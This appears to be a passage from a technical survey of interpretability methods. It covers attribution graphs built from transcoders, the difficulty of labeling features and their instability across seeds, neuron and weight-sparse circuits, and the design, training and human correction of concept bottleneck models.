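$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}, \qquad A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

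Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ measures how strongly the target $t$ responds to what the source writes. The nodes of the resulting attribution graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs, and the edge weights are the values $A_{s \to t}$.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the graph needs pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the edges' absolute values and rescale them so that the edges into each node add up to 1. If $\bar{A}$ is the matrix of these shares, the influence of one node on another over paths of every length is

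$$B = \bar{A} + \bar{A}^2 + \bar{A}^3 + \cdots = (I - \bar{A})^{-1} - I$$

Keeping only the nodes and edges that most influence the output typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the explained share of behaviour by about 20 percent.

Hundreds of nodes can remain, so researchers group features with similar roles into supernodes and label them by hand. When the 18-layer model had to abbreviate "The National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "digital" in different spellings and contexts. Only the initial D mattered for the acronym, so the researchers grouped the three features into one supernode.

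### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin".

In the simplified graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a supernode labelled "say a capital". Both branches lead to "say Austin", which raises the logit of "Austin". The graph also has a path from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas.

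Lindsey and colleagues then tested the graph on the original model by setting the features in each supernode to negative values. Suppressing Dallas weakened Texas and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. In a more specific test, they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

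The swap is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate representation of the state, since a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce Sacramento. The effects on other features are weaker evidence, because the intervention holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, and effects on features before that layer therefore agree with the graph automatically.

A broader test compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of ablating the first feature in the 18-layer model. The rank correlation was 0.72. The corrected replacement model predicted the results of interventions reasonably well one layer later, but much less well after many layers. It may match the original model on an unmodified prompt and still respond differently to an intervention.

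### How much the graphs explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, the graphs showed only a small part of the mechanism.

Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than errors. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to an error node. The completeness score measures how much of each important node's input comes from something other than errors, so nodes with some error input still get partial credit. One example graph for the 18-layer model had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library, reaches about 0.8 and 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Neither score covers how attention weights are computed, since the graphs take those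 weights as given.

This omission can remove the most interesting step. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the graph shows that the model outputs "Sally" because that word occurred earlier, but not why the model attended to it, which is what the induction circuit explains. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention through interactions between features.

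Error nodes can also hide the mechanism. When a request for malware was disguised with odd spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace why the model refused. The graphs also leave out inactive features, although a model may answer a question because other features have suppressed its "can't answer" features.

In 2026, researchers extended transcoders to models that process images. Yang and colleagues traced circuits in Gemma-3-4B, which takes images and text. *DifFRACT* replaced 32 MLP blocks in an image generator with transcoders. In an image classifier, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* found that replacing only late layers left accuracy close to the original, but replacing all layers for the entire image reduced it.

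An attribution graph describes only one prompt. A circuit for all prompts would need fixed weights between features, but features share the residual stream, so two that never occur together can still have a large weight between them. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) shows this in a one-layer transformer. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" is to "utions" as the next token, which never follows "IN" in the training data. Removing the 70 percent of weights with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01, but the weights that help the model outnumbered the original transformer's parameters.

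### Why a name is only a hypothesis

SAEs and transcoders produce features without labels. To label one, researchers read the texts that activate it most, look at which output tokens it promotes and check its connections to other features. Language models can also write the labels, though Ameisen and colleagues generally found human labels more reliable. Researchers often score a label by giving it to a language model and measuring how well that model predicts where the feature is active in new text.

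A high score shows that the label fits the feature's activity on the test texts, but other labels may fit equally well. Addition allows a stricter test, because researchers can record a feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Ameisen and colleagues found that one feature responded when a number ending in 6 was added to a number ending in 9. They had earlier labeled it as representing sums that end in 5, based on its activity on ordinary text. Both labels fit 36 + 59, but only the earlier label fits 37 + 58.

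Labels can also be too general. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, so a feature labelled "say 'during'" covers only some of the contexts in which the model says it. Many features are less specific when they are weakly active, so the texts that activate a feature most can make it look more specific than it is.

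### Different seeds, different features

A more basic objection is that the features may depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets their initial weights. In SAEs with 131,000 features trained on one MLP block of Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features were shared across seeds. SAEs with the L1 penalty were more stable than those with TopK. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers one useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

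One reply is that the runs agree more than a comparison of single features suggests. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that the features that rarely reappear tend to lie in the same low-dimensional subspaces in every run. Two runs may describe the same plane with different pairs of axes. This would make the subspace safer to study than any one feature in it, but it would not help someone who wants to name that feature.

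Other researchers have changed the training to make the features more reproducible. *Aligned Training* (2026) ties the direction each feature reads to the direction it writes. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) replaces the single encoding step with a separate search for the best sparse description of each activation. Both methods improved agreement between runs, and the second also recovered the true features almost perfectly from artificial data. Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, and agreement between runs doesn't show that they have been found. The runs could agree because they share a bias, such as the L1 penalty's tendency to merge features that occur together.

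A third reply is that a conclusion can be stable even if the features are not. *PhysSAE* (2026) studied networks trained to solve physics equations and found low agreement between SAE features from different seeds, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.35 (1 would mean identical directions). But its measure of how localised the causal effects are was stable across separately trained networks. A circuit made of features could be checked similarly by training a second SAE and seeing whether it leads to the same explanation.

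### Circuits made of neurons

Neurons need no second network, so using them avoids both error terms and dependence on an SAE's seed. Researchers had mostly rejected them because circuits of neurons seemed too large. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons measured the wrong thing, because Marks and colleagues had used the individual numbers in an MLP block's output, which mixes the neurons together, instead of the neurons' activations. On the same verb tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, neuron activations gave circuits about 100 times smaller.

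SAE features still had a slight advantage over neurons when the researchers scored components with integrated gradients. RelP, which replaces gradients with relevance scores, closed the gap between neurons and SAEs on MLP outputs. About 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed nearly all the behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues also repeated the Dallas study on Llama 3.1 8B and found small groups of neurons that link a city to its state. Steering these neurons changed the model's answer.

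Even a small circuit of neurons can be hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues found transcoder features easier to interpret than neurons, even when they considered only strong neuron activations. Li and Subramani found that neuron circuits can also vary widely from one example to the next.

### Networks trained to have few connections

Another approach is to train a network whose components are easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron then has only a few input and output connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

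The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks and trained a mask to find the smallest circuit that could perform each one with every other component fixed at its average activation. Circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model with the same loss on its training text.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and the circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 connections. At the opening mark, the first MLP block computes one number that indicates the presence of any quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first number to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the output.

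Another circuit averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text to determine whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause errors. The full model made these errors, and so did dense models of similar ability.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues do not expect the method to produce frontier models. They also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with learned "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became more likely to choose the other mark. This result is preliminary and covers very simple behaviour.

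A small, readable circuit may also misrepresent the sparse model itself. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) largely reproduced the reduction in circuit size but found serious problems with the pruning. When Drori asked for a circuit that outputs "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, pruning found one with about 30 nodes and over 95 percent accuracy, although the model had no reason to have learned this rule. In another test, the model had to choose the pronoun for the first of two people, and the pruning examples always paired a man with a woman. A circuit could therefore succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Many did so and failed when both people had the same gender, while the full model was right 81 percent of the time. Drori replaced ablated activations with zeros, and suggests that using averages, as Gao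 and colleagues did, might have given larger but more faithful circuits.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid choosing a task. They remove a single weight, find the tokens where the model's predictions change most, and have a language model write a short rule $r$ for when the weight matters. To test the rule, they restore the weight only where the rule applies, and then only where it does not. If $L_0$ is the original loss, $L_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight, and $L_r$ and $L_{\neg r}$ the losses in these two tests, the rule's score is

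$$\min\left(1 - \frac{L_r - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0},\ \frac{L_{\neg r} - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}\right)$$

Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010. Restoring it where the rule applies reduces the increase to 0.0001, while restoring it everywhere else reduces the increase only to 0.0009. Both terms are then 0.9, and so is the score. A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all tokens.

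On ten new samples of text, rules passed reliably for 15.0 percent of the nonzero weights tested in the sparse Python model and 9.6 percent in a sparse model trained on stories. The rates for two dense models were 1.5 and 0.4 percent. The rules can describe only nearby tokens, so some weights may have a clear role that the method cannot express. In the Python model, a neuron that responds to numbers had separate rules for several of its input weights, including rules for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. The single label "detects digits" would have hidden these differences. A successful rule predicts when a weight matters but does not explain what the network computes with it.

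## How a concept bottleneck model is built and corrected

The designers of a concept bottleneck model choose a set of named concepts, then train one layer of the network to match them. In other networks, researchers usually name a feature or a neuron after training, once they have seen what activates it.

### The design and its two losses

The concept encoder $g$ maps an input $x$ to $k$ concept scores, and the label predictor $f$ maps those scores to the answer:

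$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

Koh and colleagues converted ordinary image classifiers to this form by resizing one layer to $k$ neurons, one for each concept, and adding a loss that trains each neuron to predict its concept. Each training example therefore needs the true concept values $c$ as well as the true answer $y$. Later methods can obtain concept labels without human annotators. After training, the model needs only the input.

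Training uses two losses. For a photograph of a bird, where each concept is either present (1) or absent (0), they are

$$L_C = -\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big[c_j \log \hat{c}_j + (1-c_j)\log(1-\hat{c}_j)\big], \qquad L_Y = -\log \hat{y}_{y}$$

Here $\hat{c}_j$ is the predicted probability of concept $j$, and $\hat{y}_y$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct species. If the bird has a yellow crown and the encoder gives that concept a probability of 0.9, the concept adds 0.11 to $L_C$. A probability of 0.2 would add 1.61. For graded quantities, such as the severity of arthritis, both losses are squared errors.

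The most common label predictor by far is a single linear layer, according to *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 100 papers on concept bottleneck models. With a linear layer, each answer's logit is a weighted sum of the concept scores, so a reader can see how much each concept contributed.

### Three ways to train

Koh and colleagues compared three training methods, which differ in what the label predictor receives while it learns.

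In independent training, it receives the true concept values:

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c^{(i)}), y^{(i)}\big)$$

The encoder learns separately, from $L_C$ alone. The label predictor never encounters an uncertain or mistaken score until someone connects the two parts.

In sequential training, the encoder learns first, in the same way, and its weights then stay fixed. The label predictor learns from the encoder's own scores:

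$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat{g}(x^{(i)})), y^{(i)}\big)$$

It can therefore adapt to the encoder's habits, for example by giving less weight to a concept that the encoder often gets wrong.

Joint training adjusts both parts at once:

$$\hat{f}, \hat{g} = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})), y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda L_C\big(g(x^{(i)}), c^{(i)}\big)\Big]$$

The label predictor again receives predicted scores, but now errors in the answer also change the encoder. The scores can shift away from the named concepts if this improves the answer, which is one source of leakage. Increasing $\lambda$ limits the shift, and at very large values the result approaches sequential training. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary classifier.

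### Birds and knees

Koh and colleagues tested the design on two datasets in 2020. The first has 36,369 knee x-rays, which radiologists had graded for arthritis and for ten signs of it, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The second, known as CUB, has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Its 112 concepts describe features such as wing colour and beak shape. Because the crowdworkers' annotations were noisy, Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concept values, chosen by majority vote within that species.

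The knee errors in the table are root mean squared errors, with grades on a scale from 0 to 3 and concepts in units of their standard deviation. The bird errors are percentages of wrong predictions. The ordinary network has no concept layer, so its concept errors come from linear probes.

| Model | Arthritis grade | Knee concepts | Bird species | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
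| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The bottleneck did not hurt performance on the x-rays, where a sequential model trained on a quarter of the data did about as well as the ordinary network trained on all of it. On the birds, it lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and by more than 6 with the other two methods. With 112 concepts, an error of 3.4 percent per concept still means an average of nearly four wrong concepts per photograph.

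In another test, Koh and colleagues pasted training images of each species onto its own kind of background, such as a forest path, and then paired the species with different backgrounds in the test images. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7 percent of the test images, while the bottleneck models misclassified 48 to 50 percent. Several species share each concept, so a concept appears against many backgrounds in training and the encoder is less likely to rely on any one background.

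### Correcting a concept

The main attraction of the design is concept intervention, in which a person overwrites a score at test time:

1. The encoder computes the concept scores for the input.
2. The person compares the scores with the input and finds a wrong one.
3. The person replaces it with the true value.
4. The label predictor computes the answer again from the edited scores. The encoder does not run again.

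Suppose a model uses three concepts to decide whether a bird is a yellow warbler. The label predictor multiplies each concept's score by a weight, adds the results and subtracts 3. The encoder has underestimated how yellow the bird is, so a user corrects the score for "yellow body" from 0.2 to 1.

| Concept | Weight | Score | Contribution | Score after correction | Contribution after correction |
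|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow body | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Yellow crown | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Thin beak | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The logit was $0.6 + 0.6 + 0.9 - 3 = -0.9$, a probability of 29 percent. After the correction it is $3.0 + 0.6 + 0.9 - 3 = 1.5$, or 82 percent.

In many models the label predictor reads concept logits instead of probabilities, and no finite logit corresponds to a probability of exactly 1. To correct a concept, Koh and colleagues therefore set its logit to the 95th percentile of its values over the training data if the concept is present, or to the 5th percentile if it is absent. When they trained a joint model that passed probabilities to the label predictor instead, corrections worked better, but the error before any correction rose from 19.9 to 22.4 percent.

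On the x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, 2021) measured an error of 0.16 for an independently trained label predictor that received the true values of all ten concepts. Most of the model's error on this task therefore comes from the encoder.

The training method affects how well corrections work. When Koh and colleagues corrected every concept, independent models benefited most, because their label predictors had learned from true concept values. In a joint model with a very small $\lambda$, corrections slightly increased the error because the model's scores did not match the concepts well. Corrections also became less effective when a linear label predictor replaced the three-layer one for the x-rays, which Koh and colleagues could not explain.

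Researchers have since tested corrections on larger datasets. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that raising the scores of all concepts labelled as present increased accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday images, from 81.74 to 87.06 percent. The change fixed 41 percent of the wrong predictions and made 2.7 percent of the right ones wrong.

In these experiments the corrections come from the dataset's labels, but real users make mistakes and may change scores just to see what happens. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports that users' changes generally lowered the model's accuracy in a study with experts and in a lay study with an accurate model, but raised it in a lay study with an inaccurate model. Knab and colleagues note that such tests are still scarce, so the large gains in the literature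 mostly show what a perfect corrector could achieve.

### Which concept to correct first

Checking all 112 concepts for each photograph would take a person longer than identifying most birds, so the order of corrections matters. For the x-rays, Koh and colleagues used one fixed order, starting with the concept whose correction helped most on a separate set of images. For the birds, they corrected concepts in random order.

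Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared several ways to choose the order for each input. A simple one is to start with the most uncertain concept, whose score is closest to 0.5. Another considers how much a correction would change the answer. Nobody knows the true value before checking, so this method averages over both possibilities, using the current score as the probability that the concept is present:

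$$s_i = (1-\hat{c}_i)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat{y}_{\hat{c}_i=0}\,\|\,\hat{y}\big) + \hat{c}_i\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat{y}_{\hat{c}_i=1}\,\|\,\hat{y}\big)$$

Here $\hat{y}_{\hat{c}_i=1}$ is the answer after setting concept $i$ to 1, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the current answer $\hat{y}$.

For the warbler, the two methods start with different concepts. The first starts with the yellow crown, whose score of 0.3 is the most uncertain. The second starts with the yellow body, which has the largest weight, because the expected change is 0.14 for the body, 0.09 for the crown and 0.01 for the beak.

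On the bird dataset, Shin and colleagues had to correct 43 concepts in random order to halve the error, but only 12 when they started with the most uncertain. The advantage shrinks when one question settles a group of related concepts, such as the possible wing colours. They then had to correct 11 of the 28 groups in random order to halve the error, and 7 in order of uncertainty. On a set of skin images, expected change worked best, though the gains over random order were smaller. It requires $2k + 2$ runs of the label predictor, which usually take little time compared with the expert's work. *Measuring What Matters*, a set of synthetic benchmarks from June 2026, also selects the concepts most likely to change the prediction, within a fixed budget of corrections.

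### When one correction implies others

In the warbler example, the score for the yellow crown stayed at 0.3 after the user confirmed that the bird is yellow. A bird with a yellow body is more likely to have a yellow crown, but a standard concept bottleneck model doesn't use this information, so the user has to correct each related concept separately.

Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, addressed this by having the encoder predict a joint distribution over all the concept logits. The distribution is a multivariate normal with a mean $\mu$ for each concept and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that records which concepts tend to rise and fall together. When a user sets the logits of a group of concepts $S$ to new values $\eta'_S$, the means of the remaining concepts become

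$$\bar{\mu}_{\setminus S} = \mu_{\setminus S} + \Sigma_{\setminus S,S}\,\Sigma_{S,S}^{-1}\,(\eta'_S - \mu_S)$$

Suppose the correction raises the logit for "yellow body" by 4, and the covariance between body and crown is 0.6 times the variance of the body's logit. The crown's logit then rises by $0.6 \times 4 = 2.4$, from −0.85 to 1.55, which raises its score from 0.3 to about 0.82. Given this score, the label predictor above raises the probability of a yellow warbler from 82 to 93 percent. The actual model draws several sets of 0s and 1s from the distribution and averages the resulting answers.

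The size of the correction now matters more because it determines how far the other concepts move. If the encoder's logit for a present concept is already above the 95th percentile, replacing it with that percentile would lower it and push related concepts in the wrong direction. Vandenhirtz and colleagues therefore choose new logits from a region that is plausible under the predicted distribution, and move them only toward the true value. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares several such rules and finds that none is consistently best.

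Before any correction, the stochastic model identified 69.9 percent of the birds, compared with 67.7 percent for a similar model without covariances. Its accuracy also rose faster with the first few corrections. An earlier method, which predicts each concept from the previous ones, also captures relations between concepts but took 15 times as long to run.

Because the learned relations are correlations, correcting one concept can make the scores for others worse if the bird is an exception. For example, confirming a yellow body on a bird with a black crown would move the crown's score in the wrong direction, and the user might have to correct that too.

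### When the concepts are not enough

A strict bottleneck can give the right answer only if the concepts contain the information needed for it. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, states this condition, called concept completeness, as

$$I(Y; X \mid C) \approx 0$$

The concepts $C$ should contain nearly all the information in the input $X$ that is relevant to the answer $Y$. A model that has to recognise reptiles without a concept for scales is likely to violate this condition. Designers rarely know in advance which concepts a task requires, and labelling many of them is expensive, so concept sets are often incomplete. The two main remedies both make the model harder to interpret.

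#### A vector for each concept

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, give the label predictor a vector for each concept instead of a single number. From the input, the encoder computes one vector $\hat{c}_i^+$ for the case that the concept is present and another, $\hat{c}_i^-$, for the case that it is absent. It also estimates the probability $\hat{p}_i$ that the concept is present and mixes the two vectors accordingly:

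$$\hat{c}_i = \hat{c}_i^- + \hat{p}_i\,\big(\hat{c}_i^+ - \hat{c}_i^-\big)$$

If the model gives "white wings" a probability of 0.1 but a user knows the wings are white, the user can set $\hat{p}_i$ to 1, which replaces the mixture with $\hat{c}_i^+$. To make the label predictor respond to such corrections, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues corrected each concept with a probability of 25 percent during training.

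On a set of celebrity photographs with 6 concepts and 256 classes, the concept embedding model was more accurate than an ordinary network trained without concepts, and corrections improved its accuracy further. The model could also tolerate a few wrong corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest this is because even the wrong vector carries useful information about the answer. But a user sees only each concept's probability, while the label predictor uses the entire vector. For "white wings", the vectors of birds of the same species lay close together, so they contained information about the species as well as the wings. Two birds with identical concept probabilities can therefore receive different answers for reasons that the probabilities don't reveal.

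#### A side channel

The other remedy keeps one number per concept and adds a side channel, a set of unnamed numbers $\psi(x)$ that the label predictor also receives:

$$\hat{y} = f\big(\hat{c}, \psi(x)\big)$$

Koh and colleagues had warned that a side channel makes corrections unreliable, because it may contain information about the concept being corrected. If a user sets "yellow body" to 1 but the side channel still indicates a brown bird, the model's answer may not change. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that corrections had little effect on such models.

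The 2026 paper by Espinosa Zarlenga offers a fix. It adds a third loss, the error in the answer after all concepts have been set to their true values:

$$L_{\mathrm{int}} = L_Y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)), y\big)$$

Training then favors a label predictor that uses the named scores and a side channel that supplies what they lack. With only 22 of the bird concepts, an independent model without a side channel reached an accuracy of 47.6 percent. A model with a side channel of 500 unnamed numbers and the new loss reached 73.3 percent and responded well to corrections. On average, 4.3 of the five largest weights for a species were on the same concepts as in the strict model, which is about the overlap between two training runs of the strict model.

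Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a partial explanation of an accurate model is more useful than a strict model that is often wrong. The similar weights support the claim that both models use the named concepts in similar ways. But the two encoders predicted the concepts about equally well, so most of the additional 26 percentage points must come from the unnamed numbers. The strict model is less accurate, but its answers depend entirely on named scores.

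#### Correcting the side channel too

*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) combines a side channel with the stochastic approach. The encoder predicts one joint normal distribution over the concepts and 20 unnamed residual variables, so correcting a concept updates the residual variables by the same formula that updates related concepts. For example, residual variables that indicate a brown bird can change when a user says the bird is yellow. Training also includes the loss on corrected concepts.

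The tests used the bird dataset and AwA2, a set of photographs of 50 animal species, with both complete and reduced lists of concepts. The table shows accuracy before any correction. The first row gives the accuracy of a linear classifier that receives the true concept values and no image.

| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
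| True concepts only | 100% | 84.9% | 100% | 76.2% |
| Ordinary network | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Strict bottleneck | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| Stochastic | 71.3% | 49.0% | 91.9% | 68.4% |
| Concept embedding | 70.5% | 64.8% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| Residual stochastic | 71.8% | 68.2% | 92.8% | 91.8% |

All the models perform similarly with complete concept lists. With reduced lists, the two strict designs perform much worse, while the residual model recovers the lost performance. It outperforms the concept embedding model on the bird dataset and matches it on the animal dataset.

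The strict models seem to fail for different reasons on the two datasets. The nine animal concepts contain too little information to separate the 50 animals well, since even their true values give only 76.2 percent accuracy. The true values of the 22 bird concepts would give 84.9 percent, so much of the strict model's loss on birds must come from errors in the predicted concepts. Such errors do more damage when few other concepts can compensate.

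When Marcou and colleagues corrected all 22 bird concepts, the residual model's accuracy rose above 90 percent, so it was combining the corrected concepts with information from the side channel. The third loss was essential for large side channels. With 500 residual variables, corrections barely changed the accuracy unless this loss was included, in which case the model responded to them about as well as it did with 20 variables.

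Correcting one concept can still worsen the predictions for others. On the animal images, the first few corrections slightly worsened the concept predictions on average, and further corrections improved them. The residual variables also have no names. Marcou and colleagues suggest using these variables' covariances with the concepts to work out what they encode, but have so far shown only that the covariance patterns differ between variables and between images.

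### The encoder stays opaque

A concept bottleneck model makes the last step, from concepts to answer, readable, but its concept encoder is an ordinary deep network and remains opaque. If the encoder gives "yellow crown" a score of 0.9, we can't tell from the score what in the image produced it. High concept accuracy doesn't prove that the encoder detected the crown itself. Every bird of a species has the same concept labels in the bird dataset, so an encoder could score well by recognising the species first and then outputting its usual features.

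Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which estimate each pixel's influence from gradients, to find the parts of the image that affect each concept's score. For "wing pattern", the maps highlighted the whole bird in both a joint and an independent model. For "leg color", none of the three saliency methods they used highlighted the leg. They caution that saliency methods may be poorly suited to this kind of model, so the maps don't prove that the encoders ignore wings and legs. The maps are still a reason to examine the encoder before trusting that its outputs represent the concepts they are named after.

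## Where the concepts come from

Koh and colleagues had human labels for every concept in their training data. Most datasets have no such labels, so researchers need other ways to choose the concepts and to teach a network to recognise them. Knab and colleagues call the first task concept semantics and the second concept grounding. Many methods start with a list of concepts and then train the network to detect them. Others start with patterns that a network has already learned and then name them.

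### Concepts from another dataset

A post-hoc concept bottleneck model starts with a network that someone has already trained, called the backbone, and leaves its weights unchanged. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, build one as follows:

1. Find a second dataset that has concept labels, and choose 50 images that show the concept and 50 that do not.
2. Run these images through the backbone and use the two sets of activations to compute a concept activation vector $v_i$, as Kim and colleagues did.
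3. Score each image $x$ in the actual task by how far its activations $a(x)$ extend along each vector:

$$\hat{c}_i = \frac{a(x) \cdot v_i}{\|v_i\|^2}$$

4. Train a linear label predictor on these scores, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero.

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) lists other ways to obtain the vectors, such as subtracting the average activations of images without the concept from the average activations of images with it.

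With eight concepts from another dataset, the bottleneck model ranked a malignant skin lesion above a benign one 94.7 percent of the time, compared with 96.3 percent for the original network. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, 170 borrowed concepts gave an accuracy of 52.0 percent, compared with 70.1 percent for the original. On the bird dataset, an ordinary concept bottleneck model needed 20 times as many annotations to perform about as well as the post-hoc one.

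Concepts borrowed from one dataset can fail on another that looks different. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) learned concepts such as "striped" from abstract patterns and applied them to pictures of simple objects. Concept accuracy fell from 98 to 77 percent, but the label predictor still classified every object correctly, so the drop could not be detected from label accuracy.

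CLIP, a vision-language model from OpenAI, removes the need for example images. OpenAI trained its image encoder and text encoder together so that a picture and its caption receive similar vectors. If the backbone is CLIP's image encoder, the text encoder's vector for "stripes" can serve as the concept vector. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took 527 concepts for CIFAR-100 from ConceptNet, a public database of facts such as "cats have whiskers", and accuracy rose to 60.0 percent. They caution that CLIP is less reliable at representing specialised concepts, such as the blue-whitish veil that dermatologists look for in melanoma.

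To recover the rest of the accuracy, they add a side channel $r$ that reads the backbone's activations directly:

$$\hat{y} = f(\hat{c}) + r(a(x))$$

They train $r$ after fixing the label predictor $f$, so that $r$ learns to correct the errors $f$ makes when it uses only the concepts. Adding $r$ raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 52.0 to 68.0 percent with the borrowed concepts, but the 16-point gain comes from activations without names.

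Koh and colleagues pointed out that finding a concept in an ordinary network with a probe does not show how to change that concept alone. A post-hoc bottleneck avoids this problem because it predicts the label from concept scores, which a user can overwrite. But overwriting a score changes the new predictor's output, not the original network's.

### Lists written by a language model

In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) automated both the list of concepts and the concept labels, using a method that works with any backbone. For each class, they prompted the language model GPT-3 to list the most important features for recognising it, things often seen around it and broader categories it belongs to. They then deleted entries that were too long, too similar to a class name or another entry, or absent from the training images according to CLIP.

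To ground the remaining concepts, they trained a linear layer on the backbone's activations, with one neuron per concept. Let $q_i$ be the list of neuron $i$'s outputs on all training images, and $p_i$ the list of CLIP's similarity scores between those images and the concept's name. The training maximises

$$\mathrm{sim}_i = \frac{\bar{q}_i^{\,3} \cdot \bar{p}_i^{\,3}}{\|\bar{q}_i^{\,3}\|\,\|\bar{p}_i^{\,3}\|}$$

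The bar means that each list is rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the cube applies to each entry separately. An image three standard deviations above the mean therefore counts as 27, compared with 1 for an image one standard deviation above it. As a result, the neuron has to match CLIP mainly on the images that show the concept most clearly. Oikarinen and colleagues dropped any concept whose similarity stayed below 0.45 on separate images.

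Finally, they trained a linear label predictor with weights $W$ by minimising

$$L_Y + \lambda\left[\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\|W\|_2^2 + \alpha\|W\|_1\right]$$

With $\alpha = 0.99$, the penalty sets most weights to exactly zero. They chose $\lambda$ so that each class kept 25 to 35 concepts.

This was the first concept bottleneck model for ImageNet. It used 4,505 concepts and reached 72.0 percent accuracy, compared with 76.1 percent for the original network. On the bird dataset it reached 74.3 percent without using the human concept labels, compared with 76.7 percent for the original.

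### Object detectors as annotators

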